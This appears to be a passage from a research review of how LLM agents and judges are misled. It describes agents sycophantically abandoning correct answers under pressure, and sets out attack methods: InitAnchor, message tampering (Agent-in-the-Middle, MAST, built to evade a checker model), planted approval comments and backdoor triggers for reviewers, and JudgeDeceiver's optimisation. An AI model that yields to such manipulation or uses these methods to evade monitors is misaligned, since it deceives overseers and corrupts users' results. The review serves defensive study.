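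Social pressure also had an effect in the experiments by Mao and colleagues. Of the kinds they tested, authority, such as an accusation from a team leader, led to the most damage. Some agents gave in even though they had overlooked none of the available evidence. In about 59% of the runs in which Claude Opus 5 damaged the work, it had already cited the evidence for keeping it, so reminding the agent of that evidence might not help in such cases.

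An agent with no tendency to please may still abandon a correct answer if it is unsure of it and the critic sounds more certain. Mao and colleagues cite recent research that separates this kind of conformity from sycophancy.

If uncertainty is the main cause, false reversals should be more common on harder tests. The results for malicious critics allow a rough check, because for these critics the false reversal rate is the share of the original accuracy that is lost. The table gives this rate for critics that fabricated evidence in the scholarly style.

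| Test | GPT-4o: accuracy before and after | GPT-4o: false reversals | o4-mini: accuracy before and after | o4-mini: false reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 96.5% → 52.6% | 45.5% | 97.6% → 94.6% | 3.1% |
| WinoGrande | 87.1% → 31.8% | 63.5% | 91.3% → 84.6% | 7.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 44.1% → 18.4% | 58.3% | 68.7% → 58.1% | 15.4% |
| SimpleQA | 34.4% → 22.0% | 36.0% | 20.3% → 16.2% | 20.2% |

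For o4-mini, false reversals rise steadily as the tests get harder, as the uncertainty explanation predicts. GPT-4o doesn't follow this pattern. It abandoned the smallest share of its correct answers on SimpleQA, its hardest test, and the largest share on WinoGrande, which it found fairly easy. This may be partly because SimpleQA has no list of alternative answers to switch to. Wu and colleagues also found that models seemed more susceptible to bad advice on the benchmarks where they normally did better. Uncertainty therefore probably explains some of the reversals, and perhaps most of those in a model like o4-mini, but not all of them.

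### Memory against context

A language model draws on both what it learned in training and the text in its context, and the two sometimes conflict. In research reviewed by Ming and colleagues, whether models favoured memory or context varied with the wording of the prompt, the task and the model family. A critique is part of the context, so a model that favours context will tend to accept the critic's version of the facts.

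This helps explain why invented evidence did more damage to GPT-4o than stock objections, and why real web pages did even more. Unlike a stock objection, a fabricated study contains a factual claim that can compete with the model's memory.

However, a preference for context over memory can't explain the drop in accuracy on WAFER-QA's contextual questions, which was much the same as on the non-contextual ones. In the contextual questions, the passage that determines the answer is in the context too, so the preference gives the generator no reason to follow the critic's text over the passage. The critic's message arrives later and addresses the generator's own answer, but the study didn't test whether either of these made a difference.

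### When it is reasonable to give way

Some of the reversals might be sensible reactions to misleading evidence, since the generator usually can't tell that the critic is dishonest.

This defence is weak for stock objections. Suppose the only evidence about an answer is that GPT-4o gets 96.5% of such questions right. The odds that the answer is correct are then about 28 to 1, and an objection would make it probably wrong only if the critic were at least 28 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. A hypercritical critic is equally likely to object to both, so its objections are no evidence that an answer is wrong. GPT-4o will be more confident in some answers than others, and reconsidering the doubtful ones would be reasonable, but it abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when only 3.5% of all its answers were wrong.

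A generator's switch is much easier to defend when the critique quotes real pages. Aluminium smelters do use a product of crude oil, so a generator that switches to aluminium cans has arguably found a second defensible answer. The switch counts as an error under the official answer key, but the generator hasn't necessarily been fooled.

Ming and colleagues tested this by telling the generators that they could give several answers or point out an ambiguity. A generator that was weighing good evidence on both sides should often have done so. The five models usually picked one answer instead. They acknowledged more than one possible answer in only 13.7% to 26.7% of the non-contextual questions with a hypercritical critic, and in 7.8% to 15.4% with a malicious critic.

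The result counts against reasonable deference as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out. The study includes no count of how many of the 708 questions really have two defensible answers, and a generator that rightly stuck to the only good answer would also be marked as failing to acknowledge another. The contextual questions are better evidence. Their passages settle the answer and outside pages shouldn't matter, so the large drops there are hard to explain as reasonable deference.

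### Easier to mislead than to correct

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found that web moderation agents were hard to correct, which should not be the case if their only problem were deferring too much. The agents ruled on posts and users in a copy of Reddit, and on refunds and suspected fraud in the back office of an online shop. After each decision, the researchers sent the agent an appeal. The appeal was deceptive if the decision was right, for example a guilty user's claim of innocence, and honest, with valid evidence from a third party, if the decision was wrong.

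Deceptive appeals overturned 60% of the correct decisions by the GPT model and 52% of those by the Gemini model. Honest appeals fully corrected none of the wrong decisions by GPT, Gemini or the smaller of two Qwen models, and 11.1% of those by the larger Qwen model.

Part of this gap probably comes from the task. The shop agents chose among seven verdicts and the Reddit agents among eight, so an agent that changed its verdict had more wrong options than right ones to move to. The wrong decisions were also likely to involve harder cases. Sakib and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen model often accepted the evidence and admitted its mistake, but didn't take the administrative step needed to lift the ban or pay the refund. The appeals came from users, and a reviewing agent might have had a different effect.

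Bui didn't find the same resistance to correction. In a test on professional reports and calculations, Gemini models without special protection spoiled 41 of 75 sound drafts after mistaken criticism, but fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts after valid criticism. They seem to have mostly done what the critic asked, whether or not it was right. The difference may be that the valid criticism told them what to put in place of the error. Doubt alone is enough to make an agent abandon a correct answer, but to repair a wrong one, the agent also needs to know what should replace it. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o repaired only 15.2% of its wrong answers after a stock objection, compared with 62.7% on ARC-Challenge, where it knew far more of the answers and could choose from a list.

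## Do later rounds of feedback repair an early manipulation?

Most evaluations report only how often an attack succeeds in the end, so Zang and colleagues counted the corrections in each round of feedback. Most corrections came in the first round, and a manipulation that got past it usually lasted until the final decision.

The study's 112 tasks cover 16 domains, including finance, healthcare and online shopping. Each asks an agent for a decision based partly on material from an outsider. In one, a bank asks whether to directly approve a loan for a freelancer whose debt ratio is 55%. The attacker wants the loan approved and can rewrite the material about the applicant, but can't control the feedback. One honest tool returns the bank's policy, which rules out direct approval above a ratio of 50%, and another reports that the applicant can't afford more debt. The study therefore measures how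 well honest feedback corrects an initial plan influenced by manipulated material.

The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and used four feedback mechanisms. In the simplest, ReAct, the agent alternates between planning and calling tools, and revises its plan using only what the tools return. Self-Refine and Reflexion also have the model criticise its own work, and CRITIC adds information from independent sources. The researchers tried three existing attacks and calculated a correction rate for each round:

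correction rate = manipulated plans corrected in the round / manipulated plans entering the round

The first round of feedback corrected 46.0% of manipulated plans, the second corrected 12.8% of those still uncorrected, and the third corrected 7.1% of those left after that. Out of 100 manipulated plans, the first round would correct 46, the second about 7 and the third about 3. That would leave 44 uncorrected, close to the average attack success rate of 43.5%.

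### Are the survivors just harder cases?

Survivor bias could explain the falling rates even if later rounds are no weaker, because the plans that reach them may be harder to correct. Suppose half of the manipulated plans are easy to correct, and every round corrects 90% of the easy plans it receives but only 6% of the hard ones. The first round then corrects 48% of the plans. Few easy ones remain, so the second round corrects 14% of the plans it receives and the third 7%. These rates are almost the same as the observed ones, even though every round is equally effective.

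Zang and colleagues tested for this by intervening in one round at a time. In the suppression test, they forced the plan to keep the attacker's direction through the chosen round, then let the remaining rounds run normally. If all rounds were equally good, it wouldn't matter which one they suppressed, because another would catch the easy cases. In the example above, suppressing any single round would raise attack success by about 3 points. In the experiment, suppressing the first round raised attack success by 29.9 points, the second by 9.0 and the third by 3.8.

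These figures also give a rough estimate of the survivor bias. With the first round suppressed, about 73% of attacks succeeded, so the two later rounds corrected about 27 of every 100 plans. They would normally correct about 10 of the 54 plans that the first round leaves uncorrected, so the other 16 or so must come from the 46 that the first round would have corrected. Later rounds could therefore repair about a third of these easier cases, too few to make up for a failed first round.

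The cleaning test replaced the attacker's direction with a corrected one in a single round. Cleaning the first round lowered attack success by 13.7 points, to about 30%, and cleaning later rounds had smaller effects. The remaining successes suggest that the attacker's direction often came back, possibly because the misleading material was still in the agent's input.

Agents may simply be best at correcting a manipulation when they first meet it, whichever round that is, and neither test rules this out. The researchers introduced the same material at different times, always followed by the same number of feedback rounds. The attack succeeded 43.5% of the time when the material arrived before planning, 38.7% after one round, 34.4% after two and 29.9% after three. If only the first encounter mattered, these rates would be equal. Zang and colleagues call this initialization anchoring, meaning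 that a manipulation is harder to reverse when it has shaped the initial plan. The effect is moderate, since attacks introduced after three honest rounds still succeeded almost 30% of the time.

### What keeps the manipulation alive

Three further experiments varied the agent's history, its initial plan and the counterevidence, meaning facts from the tools that contradict the attacker's direction.

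| What varied | Condition | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| History | Full | 43.5% |
| History | Only the task and the previous round | 30.7% |
| History | Full, with support for the attacker's direction neutralised | 27.2% |
| Initial plan | Opposed to the attacker's direction | 6.0% |
| Initial plan | Neutral | 17.3% |
| Initial plan | Mildly biased towards it | 45.1% |
| Initial plan | Strongly biased towards it | 37.4% |
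| Counterevidence | None | 58.8% |
| Counterevidence | Whatever the agent retrieved | 43.5% |
| Counterevidence | All that the tools could supply | 18.3% |

The neutralised history kept its structure and changed only the passages that favoured the attacker, so a shorter history can't explain why fewer attacks succeeded. These agents tended to stick with their earlier direction, possibly because each plan builds on the last, whereas GPT-4o often alternated between answers when a critic objected in every round.

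Early errors seem hard to repair even without an attacker. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) reviews research in which models settled early on a wrong reading of a vague request and then struggled to recover. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) looks at experts correcting a model over several turns and suggests that corrections fail partly because wrong content accumulates in the dialogue.

The first round of feedback corrected fewer of the mildly biased plans (44.2%) than of the strongly biased ones (52.0%). A mildly biased plan still covers the right criteria, so there is less in it to criticize. In the loan case, such a plan might check income and debt but give most weight to the applicant's good repayment record. A strongly biased plan would largely ignore the debt, and that omission conflicts more obviously with the task.

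Access to counterevidence didn't reliably protect the agents. Although they could have used their tools to expose the manipulation in every task, they didn't always retrieve the evidence they needed. Giving them all the evidence cut the attack success rate by more than half, but they still made the decision the attacker wanted in 18.3% of attacks.

### An attack designed to survive the first round

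Zang and colleagues used these findings to build an attack called InitAnchor. A language model writes misleading material for practice tasks, and the attacker scores each attempt on how far it shifts the initial plan, how well the plan still fits the task, and how much of the shift remains after unfavourable facts arrive. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so a very low score on one pulls it down. The attacker uses the scores to refine a set of writing rules, then applies the rules to new material without further contact with the target.

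The attack succeeded in 76.1% of cases when the attacker could query the target up to 50 times during practice and see summaries of its plans. It succeeded in 72.0% when the attacker had no access to the target and practised on an imitation of it. Without an attack, the agents made the attacker's preferred decision 9.0% of the time. These averages cover five models and six kinds of agent, two of which had an added warning about misleading material. The first round of feedback corrected 21% of the manipulated plans when the attacker had access to the target and 25% when it did not.

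The attacked agents also planned for longer, averaging 5.1 rounds in the first setting compared with 3.9 without an attack, but the attack usually succeeded despite the extra rounds. The attack without access also worked on agents built with six commercial and open-source systems, succeeding 69.3% of the time on average. The researchers set up these agents and their tools themselves, so the result shows that the method transfers between systems, but not how often it would work against a company's own deployment.

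### Is misleading feedback worse than none?

In all these experiments, the tools gave accurate feedback. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when tools give inaccurate feedback, and whether the agent would then be better off with none.

Their main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The agent could take up to eight steps to search for and read pages before answering. The researchers kept the prompt, available actions and model settings the same, and changed only what the tool returned. In the clean condition, the agent received real evidence. In the no-feedback condition, it received none and had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the misleading condition, it received paragraphs from the wrong pages throughout the run.

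They scored the answers by F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of words in the agent's answer that appear in the reference answer, and R is the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the agent's answer. The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, and accuracy for the other two tests. In FEVER, the agent judges whether a factual claim is true. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, for which the agent had a calculator.

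| Test and model | Clean | No feedback | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (F1) | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o (F1) | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 84.2% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| GSM8K with calculator, Qwen2.5-7B (accuracy) | 83.0% | 52.0% | 14.0% |

Misleading feedback was worse than none in every case. GPT-4o's score could fall the furthest, because it could answer many of the HotpotQA questions from memory. A poor search tool doesn't explain the result. When the researchers gave Qwen a search tool that could always find the right pages, its clean score rose to 54.9, but its score with misleading feedback was still only 4.8. Qwen scored 9.5 when the wrong pages were on related topics and therefore more plausible.

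An agent can score low without believing anything false. With misleading feedback, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps, so it may often have kept searching until it had no steps left. The test therefore shows that an adversary who controls a tool can spoil an agent's work, but not that the adversary can steer the agent to a chosen answer. The models are old, and the GPT-4o and calculator results come from only 100 questions each.

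A further test measured whether the agent could recover when the first search returned a wrong but related page and every later search worked normally. Qwen scored 39.1, only 5.7 points below its clean score and well above its score with no feedback.

Another analysis supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from an agent's first step whether the run would fail. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. The model scored 0.80 on a mix of clean runs and runs with persistent corruption. When clean evidence could return after the first search, it scored 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

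In another test, corrupting only the first search result accounted for a large share of the total damage to Qwen, though GPT-4o was much more robust. The Qwen result is hard to reconcile with its recovery to 39.1. The two tests measured success differently and may have used different kinds of wrong text, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

### What decides whether an early error persists

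Qwen mostly recovered from one wrong page. The page came from a single search, and later searches brought in better evidence. The agents in the loan study often failed to recover from misleading material, even though none of their tools gave deceptive output. That material was part of the task, so the agents could reread it in every round, which may explain why the two results differ.

The agents also had different reasons to look for the truth. An agent usually can't answer a HotpotQA question without finding the relevant facts, so it has a reason to search again when a page lacks them. The loan agent could decide without consulting every tool, and its decision involved weighing several facts against each other. It had also built a plan around the misleading material before the counterevidence arrived. No experiment has varied all these conditions together, so it isn't clear which matters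 most.

*Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes informal tests in which researchers altered the working memory of an agent on a long task. When they changed the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan to the end, because it had not yet gathered any evidence to check the plan against. It often caught changes made in the middle of a run. But when the agent had cleared its history and the researchers then altered a fact it had recorded earlier, it never recovered, because the evidence for the original fact was gone.

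This is consistent with the finding that a shorter history made agents easier to correct, because the effect depends on what is removed. Deleting old plans removes support for the manipulation, but the old evidence is needed to detect it. Accordingly, a defence that Zang and colleagues tried removes earlier plans and keeps the tool results.

Even when good evidence is available again, the agent has to look for it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave two models 31 mathematics problems and falsified at most one tool result in each run, almost always the first. Repeating the call would have returned the true value. Without any checking procedure, accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and to 81.5% for Claude Sonnet 5. In another version, the agents could ask a fresh copy of the model to review a result. They were right in all 37 runs where they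 checked the false result in some way, and in 6 of the 17 where they didn't. The agents chose when to check, so they may have done so mainly when the error was easy to spot. The problems were also simple enough to solve without a tool.

Having an agent look at its surroundings again can also do harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent outdated observations during simulated household tasks, then ran each task twice from the same point, once with a recovery step and once without. In a set of 106 tasks, looking again rescued 17 runs that would have failed and spoiled 10 that would have succeeded.

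In a smaller set of 67 tasks, making the agent look again raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points, while asking it to replan without looking raised it by only 1.5. When Xiao and colleagues made the agent look again but hid what it saw, success still rose by 10.5 points. Most of the improvement therefore did not require new information, and the interruption itself may have stopped the agent from continuing on a bad course.

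In debates between agents, evidence also made more difference than extra participants. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates with no adversary. Groups that started with a wrong majority recovered only about a third of the time. Agents usually corrected local mistakes, such as misreading the question, more easily than a wrong framing of the whole problem. On two sets of questions that require several facts, access to a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

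A dishonest critic is a harder case than the outsider in the loan study, because it can give new false reasons in every round. In the date-library example, the coder may switch to the adversary's package after the first review. A later round could reverse this if the coder, or an honest second reviewer, looked up the old library in a vulnerability database that the adversary doesn't control. If every later check goes through the same dishonest reviewer, more rounds only give that reviewer more chances to defend the switch.

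## How does a manipulated message spread through a pipeline?

A false claim can spread through a pipeline because each agent's output becomes part of another agent's context. In the date-library case, suppose the reviewer reads a bogus security notice on a web page and writes that the library is unsafe. The coder replaces the library and notes in its summary that it removed an unsafe package. A documentation agent reads the summary and adds the library to the project's list of packages to avoid. The approver then sees a review, a summary and a project rule that all agree, but all three are based on the same web page, which none of them cites.

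*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general process, in which agents treat what their peers write as premises, repetition reinforces these claims, and the system stores them unverified and reuses them.

Once messages no longer show where a claim came from, the approver can't tell whether several agents confirmed it independently or just repeated it. Suppose a reviewer is four times as likely to call a library unsafe when it is unsafe as when it is safe. If three reviewers investigate independently and all object, the odds that the library is unsafe go up by a factor of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If one reviewer objects and two other agents repeat the objection, the odds go up by a factor of only 4, so an approver that treats these as three independent objections overstates the evidence by a factor of 16.

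*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) traced claims to their sources in groups where one agent gave false testimony and another gave true evidence. Of the agents that had only the true evidence after the first round, 82.87% had also picked up the false testimony by the second. Only 38.31% of those that started with the false testimony picked up the true evidence. The false testimony also travelled through longer chains of agents. However, the liar had the key role and the truthful witness had a secondary one, which may explain part of the difference.

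The result can be a false consensus, a stable state in which most agents rely on the same false claim. Reid and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. In the first, agents conform to what seems to be the majority view, and each agent that switches makes the majority look stronger. In the second, agents make the same mistake without copying each other, because they run on the same or similar models. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Even reviewers that investigate separately may therefore be less independent than they look.

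### A mathematical model of the spread

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model the spread of a single false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states or implies the claim, or if its conclusion depends on it. A coder that swaps the library without mentioning the claim has therefore adopted it, while one that mentions the claim only to reject it has not.

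The communication graph shows who reads whom. If agent i reads the output of agent j, then aᵢⱼ = 1, and otherwise aᵢⱼ = 0. The model has three other quantities:

- sᵢ(t), the adoption probability, is the chance that agent i holds the claim in round t.
- β, the transmission probability, is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ, the recovery rate, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for example because it forgets the claim or checks it.

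The adoption probability changes from one round to the next as follows:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β aᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))]

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and kept it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim but picked it up from at least one of the agents it reads. The product ∏ⱼ is the chance that none of those agents passes the claim on, assuming their attempts are independent. The coverage, S(t), is the average of sᵢ(t) over all agents. Xie and colleagues count a false consensus when coverage stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds.

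While few agents hold the claim, their expected number multiplies each round by roughly

growth factor = 1 − δ + βρ(A)

Here A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ, and ρ(A) is its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If every agent sent each of its readers a copy of everything it had just received, the number of copies in circulation would eventually multiply by ρ(A) each round. The claim spreads at first if the growth factor is above 1, which is equivalent to βρ(A) > δ.

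Take four agents that all read one another. Every copy turns into three, so ρ(A) = 3. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the growth factor is

1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3 = 2.085

If one agent starts with the claim, about 2.09 agents should hold it after one round. Growth then slows because fewer agents are left to persuade. The full equation gives about 3.0 agents after two rounds and 3.6 after three.

The values of β and δ in this example come from an experiment with five agents, and they vary between systems. For four agents built with AutoGen, a toolkit in which agents share a group chat, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10, which gives a growth factor of 1.68.

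To test how well the equation fits, the researchers gave one of the five agents a random codeword and counted how many agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials for each layout. The fitted curves were typically off by only 3 to 7 percentage points. This is weak support, because the researchers fitted each curve to just four points and could adjust both β and δ. Repeating a codeword is also different from believing a false claim. When they fitted the equation to logs of actual attacks, the typical error rose to about 17 points.

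### Why the growth condition fails for a one-way chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the output of the agent before it. The spectral radius ρ(A) is then 0, because a copy that reaches the last agent can't spread further. The product βρ(A) is also 0 and can't exceed δ, so the condition never predicts growth, however readily the agents accept each other's output.

A false claim can still reach the end of the chain. In the codeword experiment, the one-way chain had a β of 0.92, and 92% of the agents had the codeword by the end. With the same β, a claim that starts with the first of four agents has a 78% chance (0.92³) of reaching the last in a single pass.

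The spectral radius describes self-sustaining growth, which requires a loop, so there is no mathematical contradiction. But the last agent in a chain often produces the final result, so an error that reaches it can do full damage without growing. A better measure for a chain is how much error each agent passes to the next. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) takes this approach by comparing the error scores of consecutive agents.

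Xie and colleagues don't discuss this limit. Their fitted layouts include the one-way chain, but they don't mention that its spectral radius is 0, and they report the margin βρ(A) − δ only for layouts with loops. They do call their risk indicator a heuristic and say it shouldn't be treated as a calibrated prediction.

The condition can also hold when a message spreads very little. With a defence that tracked individual claims, the margin stayed slightly positive, at 0.07 to 0.15, but final coverage was only 4% to 18%. This is consistent with slow growth over a short run. An operator who knew only that the margin was positive could not tell these runs from the undefended ones, where coverage reached about 80%.

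### Six frameworks and the role of the hub

Xie and colleagues also planted an error in systems built with six common frameworks. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a move to a new data source. Each system had three or four agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain. In CrewAI and LangGraph, they formed a star, and a manager at the hub handed out work and collected the results. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents read a shared conversation.

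In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end, and in the sixth, LangChain, 89.2% had. The systems included reviewers, but they did not reliably stop the error. The test made it easy for the error to take hold because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's instructions, which an agent normally has good reason to believe.

In both star systems, an error that started with the manager spread to 100% of the agents. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The workers communicate through the manager, so an error is largely contained unless the manager adopts it and passes it to everyone.

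The gap is larger than the equation predicts. For a star of four agents, early growth from the hub should be only about 1.7 times as strong as growth from a worker, but the measured rates differed by factors of 6 and 10. The equation uses the same β in both directions, but managers may accept less from workers than workers accept from managers.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. On average, they counted 1.0 rounds with polluted output before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before a correction at step 6. But this count would rise even if late corrections worked perfectly, because more rounds pass before them. The falling correction rates that Zang and colleagues measured are better evidence.

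### One false message

An outside attacker usually can't edit an agent's instructions, so Xie and colleagues also tested an attack that adds one false message to the pipeline. The agents worked on data analysis, mathematics and science questions, with 60 runs for each combination of framework, task type and wording.

When the message stated the false claim plainly, the attack's success rate was at most about 12%, except on mathematics tasks in MetaGPT, where it was 46.7%. When the message presented the claim as company policy or as an urgent security fix, the rate rose to 76.7–100% in every framework except CrewAI, where it was 31.7–51.7%.

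The network was the same in each comparison, so β must depend heavily on how a message is worded. It also depends on details that the graph leaves out. CrewAI and LangGraph are both star networks, but the reworded attacks almost always succeeded in LangGraph and failed about half the time or more in CrewAI. The false review in the date-library case is of the more dangerous kind because it presents the adversary's package as the solution to a security problem.

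### Rewriting messages in transit

Unlike a single message, Agent-in-the-Middle, the message-tampering attack by He and colleagues, can adapt if the agents resist it. Each time the attacker's language model intercepts messages to the victim, it judges whether its previous message moved the system towards the goal, then writes a new one that suits the victim's role. The manipulation reaches the other agents through the victim's responses.

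He and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-4o agents in systems built with AutoGen and Camel. The attacker tried to add a function to a program, make the system refuse the task, or change the answer to a multiple-choice question. The table gives the range of success rates for each layout.

| Goal | Chain | Tree | Fully connected | Random links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | 77.4–93.1% | 40.7–52.3% | 43.9–72.6% | 40.8–61.2% |
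| Added function | 95.2–98.5% | 90.4–94.7% | 92.4–96.3% | 73.1–82.6% |
| Refusal | 84.5–99.3% | 69.5–93.7% | 74.8–97.1% | 63.8–96.3% |

He and colleagues suggest that the added function succeeded so often because it doesn't interfere with the program's main task, so the other agents have little reason to object. A changed answer contradicts work that the others can see. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the attack also succeeded every time it was tried on MetaGPT.

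The chain was usually the most vulnerable layout, even though it would rank as the safest under the growth condition. It had three agents with the victim in the middle, so the last agent saw only what the victim passed on. In the fully connected and random layouts, a judge read the whole discussion, including messages from agents that had received honest information.

Agent-in-the-Middle is easy to notice because its messages openly push the victim towards the attacker's goal. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents a less visible attack called MAST, which spreads the manipulation over several rounds and makes small edits to real messages.

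MAST has two stages. A planning model first chooses an overall goal for the task and divides it into smaller steps. In each round, it picks an agent to target and a way to influence it, or does nothing if tampering would be too risky. The researchers had the planner propose alternative steps in a simulated system, while a second model estimated how much damage each would do. They then trained the planner to prefer the more damaging step in each pair, using about 20,000 pairs in each of three training rounds.

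The second stage turns a step into an edited message. The edited message must have a similarity to the original of at least 0.80 for meaning and 0.92 for overall wording. Both measures compare numerical representations of the texts, and identical texts would score 1. Such limits don't guarantee that a message keeps its practical meaning. For example, changing "safe" to "unsafe" in a long review reverses the recommendation but leaves nearly all of the text unchanged.

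MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of attempts across six sets of tasks and three layouts, with agents running on Llama 3.1 70B. In the same tests, Agent-in-the-Middle succeeded in 47.6% to 84.6%. The researchers also had a checker model inspect every message. They then calculated a stealth score, which is higher when the checker catches less. MAST scored 67.5 to 82.6, compared with 12.1 to 48.5 for Agent-in-the-Middle.

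The success rates aren't fully comparable, because MAST chooses its own goal for each task while Agent-in-the-Middle is given a fixed one. Yan and colleagues count a success when the attacker's goal appears in the final output, so MAST could score well by choosing easier goals. The difference in stealth is more convincing. Without the limit on changes in meaning, the stealth score fell from 78.6 to 53.6 on the most complex tasks, while the success rate hardly changed.

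Training mattered more than the size of the planning model. A small Qwen model succeeded in 34.2% of attempts on those tasks before training and 84.5% afterwards. GPT-4o succeeded in 63.7% without special training.

| | Single false message | Agent-in-the-Middle | MAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | One message entering the pipeline | All messages to one agent | Some of the links between agents, over a long period |
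| What the adversary knows | The layout, or what past messages reveal about it | The task, but not the layout or the models | The task, the agents and the messages it intercepts |
| What an observer could see | A new claim that invokes policy or urgency | Open pressure on the victim | Small changes in otherwise ordinary messages |

The checker in these tests had to judge each message without seeing the original. Even a one-word edit would make the recipient's log differ from the sender's. Message authentication can detect such edits automatically, unless the sender is a malicious insider.

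### Does interaction amplify errors or correct them?

Agents that read each other's work can also catch mistakes. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) measured whether agents spread more mistakes than they corrected, using groups of six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The groups discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds. The paper's amplification factor compares the share of false claims in the last round with the share in the first, so a value below 1 means that the discussion reduced errors.

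Without an attack, the factor was 0.94, a slight improvement. It rose to 1.28 when one corrupted agent planted false claims in the first round, and to 1.45 when the attacker biased a verifier towards accepting false claims. It was only 1.12 when two corrupted agents made matching claims, though they planted fewer false claims than the single agent did. In a separate test, the factor rose above 1 when planted claims made up about 5% of the total, and reached 1.96 at 30%.

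In the undefended groups, the share of false claims rose with more discussion, from 8.2% after one round to 11.8% after five and 16.1% after ten. Under attack, the share was also higher in larger groups, at 15.7% for twelve agents compared with 9.4% for three. Mixing models did not solve the problem, as the mixed group had a factor of 1.34, compared with 1.20 for a group running only on DeepSeek.

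The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. In the round-by-round figures for the biased verifier, the share of false claims rises from 8.9% to 16.4%, a factor of 1.84, not 1.45. The figures for groups without an attack stay flat at about 0.6%, so their slight improvement may not be real.

A group with an amplification factor above 1 can still do better than a single agent. In one comparison, 13.1% of the single agent's claims were false, compared with 11.8% of the undefended group's, even though the group's errors had grown over the five rounds.

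The results without an attack were mild, whereas in the experiments by Xie and colleagues a planted error usually reached every agent. The kind of error probably explains much of this difference. Other agents can often recognise a mistake about a well-known fact, but they may not know where a project keeps its data, and so have no reason to doubt an outdated notice.

In Jamshidi's tests, the amplification factor was 1.18 in a ring, 1.37 in a fully connected group and 1.45 in a network where a few hubs had most of the links. The hub result agrees with the danger of an infected manager in a star, but it seems to conflict with Agent-in-the-Middle, which did best against a chain, which has few links. However, Jamshidi counted false claims across all the agents, while He and colleagues looked only at the final output. Few links limit how many agents an error can reach, but they also leave the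 last agent with fewer sources to compare. If the approver in the date-library case hears only from the coder, one successful deception is enough to get the adversary's package into the product.

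## How can an adversary corrupt a critic it does not control?

An adversary can corrupt a critic it does not control by influencing what the critic reads or what it learned in training. In the date-library case, suppose the adversary submits a patch that already contains its package and needs an honest reviewing agent to approve it. It could add a code comment telling the reviewer to approve the patch, or falsely describe the patch as tested and cleared by the security team. Or it could have planted examples in the reviewer's training data months earlier, so that one odd word in a patch makes the reviewer approve it.

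Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a review of 45 studies, describe a critic (which this research usually calls a judge) as a function:

R = P_θ(X, C)

X is the work being judged, and C is the accompanying context, such as instructions and scoring criteria. θ is the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and R is the score, ranking or verdict. The review divides attacks on judges into training-time attacks, which corrupt the judge before anyone uses it, and inference-time attacks, which change what it reads once it is in use. The comment in the code and the false description are both inference-time attacks, but the review has no separate category for false claims that sound ordinary.

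### Text in the work under review

Hidden commands like the one in the CV example only sometimes work. JudgeDeceiver, an attack from 2024, replaces the hand-written command with text optimised by a computer search. According to Al Masoud and colleagues, its average success rate was 89% to 99% against four open models, while the best hand-written attack reached about 40%.

JudgeDeceiver targets a judge that picks the best of several answers. The attacker controls one answer and can't see the others, so it makes up stand-ins and practises on a model it can run itself. The search adjusts a string of text to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

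L = L_verdict + α L_position + β L_perplexity

L_verdict is high when the judge is unlikely to choose the attacker's answer. L_position is high when the attack works only at certain places in the list of answers. L_perplexity is high when a language model assigns the string a low probability, which would make the string easier to detect. α and β are the weights on the last two terms.

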